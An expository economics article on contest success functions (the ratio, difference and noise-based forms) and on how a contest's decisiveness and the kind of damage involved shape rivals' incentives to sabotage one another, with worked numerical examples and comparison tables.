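# How the form and decisiveness of a contest shape incentives to sabotage rivals

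## What is a contest success function, and what counts as sabotage?

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover what they spent, whether they win or lose. Two colleagues who work late for months in the hope of the same promotion are in a contest, because only one can get the job and neither can recover the time. Two candidates for mayor are also in a contest, since both pay for advertisements but only one takes office. Lawsuits, patent races, lobbying, sport and war all fit the definition. An ordinary auction does not, because the losing bidders keep their money.

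A contestant can improve the odds by doing better or by making a rival do worse. Economists usually call the first productive effort and the second sabotage. To work out which is more worthwhile, they need a contest success function, the formula that gives each contestant's chance of winning from everyone's outputs. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to a production function, which gives the quantity of goods that labour and machines produce. But a contest success function gives a chance of winning, and an input that raises one side's chance lowers the other's.

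With two contestants and no draws, a contest success function must give each contestant a chance of winning between 0 and 1. The two chances must add up to 1, and each must rise with the contestant's own output and fall with the rival's. Many formulas meet these conditions, but the literature relies mostly on three families, based on the ratio of the outputs, the gap between them, or output plus luck. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that each chance can also be read as a share of the prize, which suits contests where the rivals divide it.

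### The payoff and the marginal rule

Take two contestants, 1 and 2. Contestant 1 chooses a level of productive effort, x₁, and a level of sabotage, s₁. Output, y₁, is what the contest compares: contestant 1's effort after contestant 2's sabotage has done its damage. Contestant 1's payoff is then

π₁ = p₁(y₁, y₂) · V − ½c·x₁² − ½d·s₁²

Here π₁ is contestant 1's expected payoff, and p₁ is the chance of winning, given by the contest success function. The prize V is the difference in value between winning and losing, so in a promotion contest it is the pay rise, not the whole salary. The parameters c and d set the costs of effort and sabotage. Because of the squares, each further unit adds more to the cost than the one before, much as the tenth hour of a working day is harder than the second. The parameter β, which appears in the outputs, measures the damage done by a unit of sabotage. Contestant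 2 has the same payoff with the subscripts swapped.

The squared costs are a convenience, and published models differ on this point. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Baik and Lee (2025) assume a constant cost per unit of either activity. In *Sabotage in Contests*, Amegashie (2013) applies a single rising cost to the sum of the two. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in a paper also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, the cost of sabotage includes the work of carrying it out, the work of hiding it and the punishment if someone finds out.

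The best level of each activity follows from a marginal rule: keep adding units until the last one brings in exactly what it costs.

(gain in p₁ from one more unit of x₁) · V = c·x₁

(gain in p₁ from one more unit of s₁) · V = d·s₁

Contestant 1 should increase sabotage when the left side is larger, because another unit adds more than it costs, and cut back when the right side is larger. If even the first unit costs more than it brings in, the best level of sabotage is zero.

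Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, states the two conditions together and gives a numerical example. The prize is worth 80, and each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total output. Effort costs 1 per unit, s units of sabotage cost s³/12, and each unit of sabotage removes one unit of the rival's output. Suppose two evenly matched contestants, both willing to sabotage, meet in the final of a tournament. When both outputs equal y, the marginal unit of output raises the chance of winning by 1/(4y), which is worth 80/(4y), or 20/y. This equals the unit cost of effort when y is 20. Between level rivals, removing a marginal unit of the rival's output is worth as much as adding one to your own, so sabotage should continue until its marginal cost, s²/4, also reaches 1, at s = 2. Each contestant therefore puts in 22 units of effort, loses 2 to the rival's sabotage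 and ends up with an output of 20.

The two attacks cancel out, so each side still wins half the time. Each expects 40 from the prize and spends 22 on effort and about 0.67 on sabotage, which leaves 17.33. If neither could sabotage the other, each would keep 20.

These results depend heavily on the cost assumptions. In the same example, halving the prize to 40 reduces output to 10 but leaves sabotage at 2, because the constant cost of effort fixes the value of a unit of output at 1 whatever the prize. With squared costs, a smaller prize reduces both activities. With Amegashie's single cost on the sum of the two activities, the two rules become the same equation when rivals are evenly matched. That equation determines total activity but not how it divides between effort and sabotage. The total equals the effort contestants would have made if sabotage were impossible, so every unit of sabotage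 displaces a unit of productive effort.

### What counts as sabotage

The standard definition of sabotage comes from the study of promotions inside firms. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear 1989), as quoted by Chowdhury and Gürtler, defines it as any costly actions by one worker "that adversely affect the output of another". Lazear focused on pay. When a firm rewards people by comparing them with one another, narrowing the gap between the winner's and loser's pay (a smaller V, in the notation above) reduces the incentive to undermine colleagues, so some narrowing is efficient.

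The definition does not require the contestants to be workers. Chowdhury and Gürtler recount that in the 1890s John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen who, instead of selling cash registers, followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. Their survey also includes male satin bowerbirds, which wreck the decorated bowers that females use to judge other males.

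Ordinary effort also hurts a rival, so it needs to be distinguished from sabotage. If contestant 1 works harder, contestant 2's chance of winning falls because the chances add up to 1. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that in every contest of the ratio form, extra effort by the leader also makes the trailing contestant's next unit of effort less effective, which they call suppression. Suppose again that each side's chance is its share of total output, and that the leader has 3 units to the rival's 1. More effort by the trailing side then raises its chance at a rate of about 19 percentage points per unit. If the leader moves up to 4 units, the rate drops to 16. That may well discourage the trailing side, but it still has its 1 unit of output, which sabotage would have reduced.

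Cheating and sabotage overlap, but they are not the same. A runner who takes a banned drug to raise her own output is cheating but not sabotaging anyone. A boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves to sting his opponent's eyes, as Sonny Liston allegedly did against the future Muhammad Ali, is doing both. Much sabotage is within the rules. Negative campaign advertisements, for example, are usually legal.

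Punishment and spite differ from sabotage in motive. People typically punish in response to a broken norm or unfairness, often without expecting any material benefit. Spite, which Chowdhury and Gürtler call "nastiness", is harm for its own sake, as when participants in laboratory games pay to destroy other people's money for no gain. A saboteur harms a rival to improve their own chance of winning the prize. Motives are hard to observe, and a powerful contestant can present one as another. The survey's example is the Burmese junta's detention of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, which the junta presented as punishment and which removed its main political rival.

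Effort is called productive if it raises the contestant's own output, whether or not anyone else benefits. Lobbying by two firms for the same licence is productive in this sense, even though both may be wasting money from society's point of view. Sabotage can also do some good, as when a politician damages a rival by exposing the rival's lies and so informs voters.

Baik and Lee extend the term to sabotage of one's own side. In their model, regions compete to host something like an airport, and residents who dread the noise work against their own region's bid because the prize has a negative value for them. Usually the target is a competitor, often a particular one. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) distinguishes between lobbying effort that improves a contestant's own performance and effort that reduces the performance of particular rivals.

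### How sabotage reaches the rival

The most direct form of sabotage targets the rival's output. The attacker spoils the rival's completed work or makes it count for less, as Patterson's salesmen did with the cancelled orders. Most of the models Amegashie reviews take this form.

Sabotage can also raise a rival's costs. In *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012), contestants first choose how much to sabotage, which raises the cost of each unit of the other's effort, and then choose how hard to work. This sabotage leaves the success function unchanged and works by leading the victim to choose less effort.

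To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose that V is 100 and c is 1 in the payoff above, that each contestant's chance of winning is their share of total output, and that there is no sabotage of output. Under the marginal rule, each contestant then exerts 5 units of effort and has an even chance of winning. If contestant 1 doubles contestant 2's cost parameter, contestant 2's effort falls to about 3.5 units, while contestant 1's falls only to 4.9, and contestant 1 wins 59% of the time. Contestant 1's payoff rises from 37.5 to about 46.4, before subtracting the cost of the sabotage.

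The third channel is the value the rival places on winning. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models this indirectly, in a knockout tournament with four contestants. Before the semi-finals, a contestant can support the weaker player in the other semi-final. The support makes winning that match worth more to the weaker player, who therefore fights harder and may knock out the opponent the supporter would rather not meet in the final.

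The cost and valuation channels are nearly equivalent mathematically. Amegashie and Runkel note that a payoff of pV − αe, where e is effort and α its unit cost, equals α times (pV/α − e). Multiplying a contestant's costs by α therefore changes its behaviour exactly as dividing its valuation by α would. In the calculation above, contestant 2 would have made the same choice if its costs had stayed the same and its valuation had fallen from 100 to 50. The equivalence holds only if the attack scales all of the victim's costs. An attack that raises the cost of honest work but leaves the cost of the victim's own sabotage unchanged gives the victim a reason to switch from honest work to sabotage, which a lower valuation would not.

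### Decisiveness and equilibrium

Suppose one contestant's output is 110 and the other's is 100, a lead of 10%. In one contest, the leader wins 52 times out of 100, hardly better than a coin toss. In another, the same two outputs give the leader 90 wins out of 100. The contestants are identical in both cases, and what differs is the decisiveness of the contest: how strongly a given lead in output raises the chance of winning. (In the ratio form, an exponent of 1 produces the first figure, and an exponent of about 23 the second.)

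Jia and colleagues explain decisiveness in terms of noise. At one extreme, the contest is a lottery in which effort makes no difference. At the other, luck plays no part and the contestant with the higher output always wins. This is called an all-pay auction because every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins the prize. Real contests fall in between. For example, a ten-question quiz is a less decisive test of knowledge than a three-hour exam. Hirshleifer calls decisiveness the "mass effect parameter", and other authors call it "discriminatory power".

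Decisiveness also affects whether the predicted equilibrium is pure or mixed. In both, neither contestant could do better by changing its strategy alone. In a pure equilibrium, each contestant chooses one level of effort and one of sabotage, while in a mixed equilibrium, each picks its levels at random from a range, according to set probabilities.

Contestants in an all-pay auction randomise because no pair of definite spending levels is stable. If two rivals for a prize of 100 each spend 30, either one could spend 31 and win outright. They outbid each other until one would be better off spending nothing. The other can then cut back to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to bid again. The mixed equilibrium still allows predictions. By the formula that Amegashie and Runkel use, a contestant who values the prize at 100 beats one who values it at 50 three times out of four. But the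 marginal rule, which describes a single best level of each activity, does not carry over unchanged to such cases.

Where a pure equilibrium with some of both activities does exist, dividing the second marginal rule by the first gives

(gain in p₁ from one more unit of s₁) ÷ (gain in p₁ from one more unit of x₁) = d·s₁ ÷ (c·x₁)

The left side is the relative return to sabotage, and the right side contains contestant 1's chosen mix of activities, weighted by their costs. V has dropped out because a bigger prize raises the value of both kinds of gain in the same proportion. Decisiveness might drop out in the same way. Between closely matched rivals, a more decisive contest increases how much a unit of either effort or sabotage adds to the chance of winning. If both increase in the same proportion, contestants will do more of each but keep the same mix. If one increases faster, the mix will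 change.

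## How do the ratio, difference and noise forms turn effort into a chance of winning?

Decisiveness can change a contestant's mix of effort and sabotage only through the success function, so it helps to see how each formula works when nobody sabotages anyone. Each contestant's output then equals their effort. In the ratio form, contestant 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = y₁^r ÷ (y₁^r + y₂^r)

In the logistic version of the difference form, it is

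p₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(y₁ − y₂)))

In the noise-based form, chance adds a random amount of luck to each output, and the higher total wins:

p₁ = chance that (y₁ + luck₁) > (y₂ + luck₂) = G(y₁ − y₂)

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and G(z) is the chance that contestant 2's luck exceeds contestant 1's by less than z. The exponent r and the factor k measure decisiveness directly. In the noise form, the contest becomes more decisive as luck varies less.

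Suppose contestant 1 leads by 50 units, first with 100 against 50 and later with 1,100 against 1,050.

| Form | 100 against 50 | 1,100 against 1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, r = 1 | 66.7% | 51.2% |
| Ratio, r = 3 | 88.9% | 53.5% |
| Difference (logistic), k = 0.02 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Noise-based, normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 50 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The parameter values are arbitrary, so only the comparison along each row matters. Under the ratio form, the ratio of the two efforts falls from 2 to about 1.05, and the lead loses most of its effect on the chance of winning. Under the other two forms, a lead of 50 gives the same chance of winning at any level of effort. A raffle follows the ratio form, because 50 extra tickets are a large advantage over someone who holds 50 and a small one over someone who holds 1,050. An exam follows the noise form if the marker makes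 errors of the same size on every script.

### The ratio form

Gordon Tullock introduced the ratio form in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win political favours. The odds, one side's chance divided by the other's, are (y₁/y₂)^r, so only the ratio of the outputs matters. A contestant with twice the rival's output has odds of 2 to 1 when r is 1, 8 to 1 when r is 3, and about 1,000 to 1 when r is 10. With r = 1 the contest is a lottery in which each unit of output counts as one ticket. As r approaches zero, output stops mattering. As r grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction.

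One more unit of output raises contestant 1's chance by

r · p₁ · p₂ ÷ y₁

The product p₁·p₂ is largest when the two sides are level and shrinks as either pulls away. Dividing by y₁ reflects the fact that one more unit adds proportionally less to a large output than to a small one. In the lottery, with outputs of 100 and 50, another unit would raise the leader's chance by 0.22 percentage points and the trailing side's by 0.44.

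This expression and the marginal rule together give the equilibrium. Suppose both contestants value the prize at V and each unit of effort costs 1. When both exert effort x, p₁·p₂ is ¼, so the last unit of effort adds rV/(4x) to a contestant's expected winnings. This equals its cost when x = rV/4. Each contestant then expects a payoff of V/2 − rV/4, which is negative if r is greater than 2. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) explains that the symmetric pure equilibrium breaks down at this point. A contestant would rather spend nothing than lose money on average, which starts the same cycle of dropping out and coming back as in the all-pay auction.

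The formula rV/4 predicts spending poorly beyond that point. In a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt with a prize of 8 dollars and r = 3, it predicted that each participant would spend 6 dollars, or 12 between them, but they spent an average of 3.34 each. Baye and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the two sides' expected spending never exceeds the prize, which here means an average of at most 4 each. They also solve some small cases exactly. With a prize of 3, r = 3 and bids in whole units, each contestant bids 0 one time in seven, 1 three times in seven and 2 three times in seven. The average bid is about 1.29, while the formula gives 2.25.

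The limit of 2 on r applies when each unit of effort costs the same. With squared costs, as in the payoff introduced earlier, the limit is 4. Substituting z = x² makes the cost per unit of z constant and changes the exponent from r to r/2, which must not exceed 2.

### The axioms behind the formulas

Why raise outputs to a power, and not apply some other increasing function? Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, answered by starting from general properties, or axioms, and working out which formulas satisfy them. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, states the axioms one by one:

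- Anyone with a positive output has a positive chance of winning.
- Each contestant's chance rises with their own output and falls with anyone else's.
- Swapping two contestants' outputs swaps their chances, so names do not matter.
- The outputs of people who are not taking part do not affect the contest.
- If a contestant drops out, the relative chances of those who remain stay the same.

Together these are equivalent to a formula in which each contestant's chance of winning is φ(y) divided by the sum of everyone's φ(y), for some increasing function φ.

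One further axiom then determines φ. If multiplying every output by the same number t leaves all the chances unchanged (scale invariance), then φ(t·y₁)/φ(t·y₂) must equal φ(y₁)/φ(y₂). Setting y₂ to 1, and scaling φ so that φ(1) = 1, gives φ(t·y₁) = φ(t)·φ(y₁). The only increasing functions with this property are powers, so φ(y) is y^r, which gives the ratio form. If instead adding the same amount to every output leaves the chances unchanged (translation invariance), the same steps show that φ must turn sums into products. It is then the exponential e^(ky), which gives the logistic form. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two invariance axioms and include both forms as special cases.

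The axiom about dropping out is the most debatable. Corchón gives the example of a league of three teams that play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 always takes 4 points from its matches with Team 2, which gets 1. Team 2 always beats Team 3 twice. Half the time Team 3 wins both its matches with Team 1, and half the time Team 1 wins both. In the first case Team 2 wins the league with 7 points, and in the second Team 1 wins with 10, so each is champion half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 would always win, but the axiom implies that the two teams would still have equal chances.

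With only two contestants, the last two axioms don't restrict the formula, because no contest remains if one contestant drops out. Scale invariance then requires only that the chance of winning depend on the ratio of the outputs, and many formulas besides Tullock's meet that requirement. The axioms therefore support Tullock's exact formula much less strongly when there are two contestants than when there are more.

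Corchón also objects that difference forms depend on the units of measurement. Restating two firms' spending in cents instead of dollars makes the gap between them a hundred times larger. This is a problem only if k stays the same. Since k is a rate per dollar, dividing it by 100 restores the original chances. But the two forms differ in substance when both sides actually double their efforts. Under the ratio form the chances stay the same, while under the difference form the gap doubles and the leader benefits.

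### The difference form

Hirshleifer proposed the logistic form in 1989 because he thought the ratio form described conflict poorly. Some countries live at peace, and others surrender without losing everything. Under the ratio form, however, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that makes any, and neither peace nor surrender can be an equilibrium. If both sides make no effort and split the prize, either can take all of it with the smallest possible effort. If one side surrenders, the victor would keep cutting its own effort towards zero, and at some point even a token effort by the other side would be worthwhile.

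His other objection was that, in the ratio form, returns to effort always start to diminish too early. In battle, he argued, the biggest gain comes from going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more, so returns should increase until the two sides are level. With r = 3 and a rival output of 100, they start to diminish at an output of 79, when the chance of winning is only a third. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves more generally that if a smooth success function depends only on the ratio of outputs, treats both sides alike and always rewards effort, its returns cannot start to diminish exactly where the two sides are level.

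In the logistic form, one more unit of output raises the chance of winning by

k · p₁ · p₂

In the difference form, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by the same amount for either side, however far apart they are, and by the most when they are level. Hirshleifer's first numerical example shows that peace is possible under this form. Let the decisiveness parameter k be 0.04, let both sides value the prize at 100, and let effort cost 1 per unit. If neither side makes any effort, each has a half chance of winning, and the first unit of effort would add 0.04 × ¼, or one percentage point. That gain is worth 1, the same as the unit's cost, and later units are worth less. Neither side has a reason to start fighting, so each keeps 50. In a lottery with the same prize and costs, each side would spend 25 and keep 25.

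In his second example, contestant 1 values the prize at 400 and contestant 2 still values it at 100. Contestant 1 puts in about 65.8 units of effort, contestant 2 puts in none, and contestant 1 wins 93.3% of the time. Contestant 1 expects a net gain of 307.4 and contestant 2 expects 6.7. Contestant 2 has no reason to put in effort, because a unit would cost 1 and add only 0.25 to expected winnings. In a lottery with the same valuations, the marginal rule gives efforts of 64 and 16, so contestant 2 would win a fifth of the time but expect a net gain of only 4.

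Peace can also be an equilibrium under a ratio form. Jia and colleagues mention a variation that adds a constant b to each side's term. With r = 1, side 1's chance of winning becomes (y₁ + b)/(y₁ + y₂ + 2b), so a side that makes no effort still has some chance. When neither side is making any effort, the first unit is worth V/(4b). With V = 100 and b = 25, this equals its cost of 1, so peace is an equilibrium. Peace therefore requires the gain from the first unit of effort to be limited, which Tullock's original formula rules out.

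Peace also requires that the first unit of effort cost something. With squared costs, a very small effort costs almost nothing, so both sides make some effort even under the logistic form. If V is 100, k is 0.04 and c is 1, each side makes one unit of effort. Hirshleifer pointed out that rising marginal costs can also produce equilibria in which two unequal sides both fight. Constant costs rule this out under his formula because the last unit of effort raises both sides' chances equally, so it cannot be worth exactly its cost to both if one values the prize more.

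With constant costs and k = 0.04, the best reply for a contestant who values the prize at 400 is to make about 66 units more effort than the rival, until the rival's effort reaches about 307. Beyond that point, the best reply is to make no effort. If both contestants' valuations rise from 100 by the same amount, however small, their best replies no longer meet and no pure equilibrium remains.

Hirshleifer left such cases unsolved. Ewerhart shows that, for logistic luck and many other smooth kinds of luck, the contest has exactly one equilibrium, which takes one of four forms. There is peace if neither side values the prize at more than 4/k, and submission if one side values it highly enough and the other does not. In what he calls insurgency, the stronger side commits a fixed amount, while the weaker side usually commits nothing, but occasionally attacks with more than that amount. In war,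 both sides randomise.

Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, use a simpler version of the difference form:

p₁ = ½ + a(y₁ − y₂), but never below 0 or above 1

If a is 0.005, a lead of 50 gives a 75% chance of winning. Each unit of effort adds half a percentage point until the lead reaches 100, after which more effort adds nothing. Because the formula is simple, Che and Gale could work out equilibria for every level of decisiveness. The formula corresponds to a contest in which the difference between the two sides' luck is equally likely to take any value from −100 to 100. However, the abrupt cutoffs at those limits affect the results. When Ewerhart repeats his analysis with this formula, insurgency is an equilibrium only if the weaker side's valuation is exactly 1/a.

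Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits battles on open ground with full information and no fatigue, while the difference form suits conflicts with refuges, poor information and fatigue, where the loser can save something. Sorokin and Matros note that when the distribution of luck has a single peak, as is usual, extra effort by the leader eventually makes the trailing side's effort less effective in the difference form, as it does in the ratio form. Neither form can therefore describe a contest in which the leader's effort always makes the trailing side's effort more effective, as might happen in research where discoveries leak out quickly.

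### The noise-based form

The model of contests as output plus luck comes from labour economics. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) consider a firm that sets one wage for the winner of a promotion and another for the loser. Each worker chooses how much to invest in skill, luck raises or lowers their output, and the firm promotes the worker with the higher output, regardless of the margin.

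An extra unit of effort changes the result only when luck would otherwise have left the worker just short. It therefore raises the chance of winning by g(y₁ − y₂), the density of the difference in luck at the current gap in output. Loosely, this is the likelihood that the difference in luck almost exactly cancels that gap. If each side's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, another unit adds 0.56 percentage points when the sides are level, 0.44 when one leads by 50, and only 0.01 when one leads by 200, because luck rarely overturns such a large lead.

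When two workers are equal, the marginal rule sets the cost of the last unit of effort equal to V·g(0). With a prize of 10,000, squared costs and c equal to 1, each worker makes about 56 units of effort. If the standard deviation of luck falls to 40, effort rises to about 71. If it falls to 25, the rule gives 113 units, which would cost each worker about 6,366, more than the 5,000 that an even chance at the prize is worth. Either worker would do better by making no effort, so the pure equilibrium fails, much as it does in the ratio form when r is too high. Lazear and Rosen conclude that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

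More luck, then, usually means less effort, but variance is the wrong measure of luck here. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows this by comparing two distributions of luck that both range from −1 to 1. One has a tent-shaped density, with values near zero the most likely, and a variance of 1/6. The other has a V-shaped density, with values near the extremes the most likely, and a variance of 1/2. Two players exert the same effort under both, because the density at a tie is the average of the luck density over its own distribution, which is 2/3 in each case. With four or more players competing for a single prize, the tent-shaped luck leads to less effort despite its lower variance.

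One kind of luck is more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles is at least as large as the distance between the same percentiles of the other, and larger for some pairs. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that equilibrium effort is lower under the first kind, for every number of equal players and every way of dividing the prizes by rank, if and only if it is more dispersed in this sense. Their proof covers contests with enough luck for a symmetric pure equilibrium. Doubling every luck value, for example, makes luck more dispersed and so lowers effort. Reducing r in the ratio form has the same effect, because 1/r acts as the scale of the luck behind that formula.

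The players must also be equal, because Drugov and Ryvkin find that more luck can increase effort when they are unequal. Suppose one side has a fixed advantage of 100 and both make the same effort. If the standard deviation of each side's luck is 25, another unit of effort by either side raises its chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 50, the increase is 0.21 points. Extra luck makes an upset more likely, so both the weaker and the stronger side have more reason to make an effort.

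### How the forms connect

The ratio and difference forms are the same formula applied to different measures of output. Since y^r equals e^(r·ln y), where ln is the natural logarithm, the ratio form is the logistic form with ln y in place of y and r in place of k. The gap in ln y is 0.69 when outputs are 100 and 50, but less than 0.05 when they are 1,100 and 1,050. This is why the 50-unit lead loses its value in the first two rows of the table.

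A race gives the simplest derivation of the lottery. Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same discovery, the first to find it wins, and each succeeds at a constant rate equal to its output. In any short interval of length dt, their chances of success are about y₁·dt and y₂·dt. If exactly one of them succeeds in that interval, the chance that it is laboratory 1 is y₁/(y₁ + y₂). Because the rates are constant, the same holds for every interval, so this is also laboratory 1's chance of winning the race. For example, if laboratory 1's rate is two discoveries a year and laboratory 2's is one, laboratory 1 wins with a chance of two-thirds.

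Luck that multiplies output can produce the same result. Suppose each contestant's output is multiplied by a random number from the exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an event that happens at a constant rate, and the highest product wins. With two contestants, the first one's chance of winning is again y₁/(y₁ + y₂), a derivation that Jia and colleagues credit to Hirshleifer and Riley. With three contestants, the ratio formula no longer holds. If the outputs are 2, 1 and 1, the leader wins 53.3% of the time, while a lottery would give 50%. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, found a distribution that works for any number of contestants, the inverse exponential. For r = 1, using it amounts to dividing each output by an exponential number instead of multiplying. The highest result then belongs to whoever has the shortest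 wait relative to their output, who is also the winner of the race.

The logistic form comes from the same race if each contestant's success rate is e^(ky) instead of y. Taking logarithms turns the random waiting time into luck that adds to output. This luck follows the extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, which has a longer tail on the side of good luck. Normally distributed luck gives a similar curve but no simple formula, which is probably why economists use it less often, as Jia and colleagues suggest.

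The choice between the ratio and difference forms thus depends largely on how luck affects output. If luck adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on output, as when a misjudged exam question takes the same number of marks from a strong student as from a weak one, the gap between the outputs matters. The ratio matters if luck changes output by a percentage. For example, a bad season may cut the crop by a fifth on large and small farms alike.

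A patent race is equivalent to a ratio-form contest, or lottery, only under certain conditions, which Baye and Hoppe give in work that Jia and colleagues review. One is that the firms barely discount the future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a firm with a success rate of 2 a year against a rival's 1 values its position at 64.5% of the prize, rather than two thirds, because the prize may take time to arrive. Baye and Hoppe also describe a contest in which the best idea wins, rather than the first. If every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, a firm that runs 20 experiments beats one that runs 10 two times out of three, as in a lottery.

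Partial progress also doesn't count in the simple race, since a laboratory that has searched for years is no closer to a discovery than one that started yesterday. If the prize instead goes to the first laboratory to make two discoveries, the one that works twice as fast wins 20 times out of 27, or about 74% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 1.5. Requiring more than one success makes the contest more decisive because a single lucky break isn't enough to win. *A Threshold Interpretation of the Ratio-Form Contest Success Function* takes a related approach and derives the ratio form as the limit of a contest with several rounds and threshold levels of success.

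## Does sabotage subtract from a rival's output or divide it?

Sabotage can subtract a fixed amount from a rival's output or reduce it by a fixed proportion, and which it does affects who gains most from it. A thief who drives off 20 sheep takes the same number from a flock of 50 as from a flock of 500, while a disease that kills a fifth of each flock kills 10 sheep in the smaller one and 100 in the larger.

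Subtractive sabotage removes a fixed amount of the rival's output per unit:

y₂ = x₂ − βs₁

Proportional sabotage divides the rival's output by a factor:

y₂ = x₂ ÷ (1 + βs₁)

Swapping the subscripts gives contestant 1's output. Many papers call the two kinds of sabotage additive and multiplicative. In the first formula, β is how many units of output one unit of sabotage destroys. In the second, 1/β is the amount of sabotage that halves the rival's output. If β is 0.05, then 20 units of sabotage cut output to a half, 40 units to a third and 60 units to a quarter. Each extra unit does less damage than the one before, and no amount reduces output to zero, whereas subtractive sabotage can.

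John H. Patterson sent salesmen to talk his competitors' customers into cancelling. The damage was roughly subtractive, because each salesman could persuade only so many customers a day. A rumour that the competitors' cash registers kept breaking down would have done proportional damage if it had put off one customer in ten.

### Why the scale of output matters

The same attack can be subtractive on one scale and proportional on another, as chess ratings show. Under the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings determines their expected results. Leaving draws aside, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a player's rivals keep him awake all night and he plays 120 points below his usual rating, then on the rating scale this is subtractive sabotage in a difference-form contest.

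Each player's strength can also be measured by a number that grows tenfold with every 400 rating points. A player's odds of winning are then the ratio of their strength to their rival's, and an attack that takes away 120 points almost exactly halves the target's strength, whatever it was before. On this scale, the same attack is proportional sabotage in a ratio-form contest, although the game and the players' chances are unchanged.

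Logarithms make the same point for any output. Taking the logarithm of the proportional formula gives

ln y₂ = ln x₂ − ln(1 + βs₁)

Halving an output lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69, whether the output falls from 100 to 50 or from 1,000 to 500. The ratio form is the logistic difference form applied to the logarithms of outputs, so sabotage that cuts a rival's output by a given proportion in the ratio form is equivalent to sabotage that subtracts a fixed amount from the logarithm of that output in the difference form.

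The terms "subtractive" and "proportional" are therefore defined only once the scale of output is fixed. The payoff introduced earlier fixes it, because it states costs in terms of effort, and a unit of effort yields a unit of output when there is no sabotage. If effort is hours of work, the question is whether a given act of sabotage removes more output from a rival who works 60 hours than from one who works 30.

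The form of the success function depends on whether luck adds to output or multiplies it. Models of conflict often assume that it multiplies output, but Ewerhart and Sun argue in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that additive luck may be equally plausible, depending on the application. Sabotage need not work the same way as luck. For example, the weather may change a harvest by a percentage, while a thief may take a fixed number of sacks.

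### The relative return in four cases

Two success functions and two kinds of damage give four combinations. In each, the relative return to sabotage is the product of two ratios.

In the ratio form, adding a unit to y₁ raises contestant 1's chance by r·p₁·p₂ ÷ y₁, and removing a unit from y₂ raises it by r·p₁·p₂ ÷ y₂. Removing a unit from the rival's output is therefore worth y₁/y₂ times as much to contestant 1 as adding a unit to their own. In the difference form, both changes raise the chance by k·p₁·p₂, so they are worth the same.

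The second is the ratio of the output a unit of sabotage destroys to the output a unit of effort adds. With subtractive damage, a unit of sabotage destroys β units of the rival's output and a unit of effort adds 1 to the contestant's own, so the ratio is β. With proportional damage, contestant 1's next unit of sabotage destroys βx₂/(1 + βs₁)² of contestant 2's output. A unit of effort adds only 1/(1 + βs₂) to contestant 1's own output, because contestant 2's sabotage shrinks it. The ratio is therefore βx₂(1 + βs₂)/(1 + βs₁)².

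Multiplying the two ratios gives the relative return for contestant 1:

| Success function | Damage | Relative return to sabotage | Side with the higher relative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Subtractive | βy₁/y₂ | The leader |
| Ratio | Proportional | βx₁/(1 + βs₁) | The side that puts in more effort, if both sabotage equally |
| Difference | Subtractive | β | Neither |
| Difference | Proportional | βx₂(1 + βs₂)/(1 + βs₁)² | The side whose rival puts in more effort, if both sabotage equally |

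The parameters r and k cancel out of all four expressions, so decisiveness can change the relative return only by changing the efforts, sabotage and outputs in them. The last two rows also hold for the noise-based form, because the density g(y₁ − y₂) multiplies both gains and so cancels too.

In this example, contestant 1 exerts 100 units of effort, contestant 2 exerts 60, and each carries out 10 units of sabotage. β is set to 2 for subtractive damage and 0.05 for proportional damage, so that contestant 2's output is 40 either way. Contestant 1's output is 80 under subtractive damage and about 66.7 under proportional damage. The last two columns show what happens if contestant 1 doubles its sabotage to 20 units and nothing else changes.

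| Success function and damage | Contestant 1 | Contestant 2 | Contestant 1, after doubling | Contestant 2, after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, subtractive | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, proportional | 3.3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Difference, subtractive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference, proportional | 2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

In the first row, with r = 1, another unit of effort would raise contestant 1's chance of winning by 0.28 percentage points, while another unit of sabotage would raise it by 1.11. Contestant 1 leads with a large output, so adding a unit changes the ratio little, while taking a unit from the rival's small output changes it a lot. Successful sabotage also makes further sabotage more attractive relative to effort. When contestant 1 doubles its attacks, its return to sabotage relative to effort doubles, and contestant 2's falls by half.

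The last row shows the opposite pattern. Contestant 1 has less left to destroy, so its relative return falls from 2 to 1.1. Contestant 2 now loses half of what it produces, so its own effort gains it less and its relative return rises from 3.3 to 4.4. Under these assumptions, sabotage encourages the victim to retaliate.

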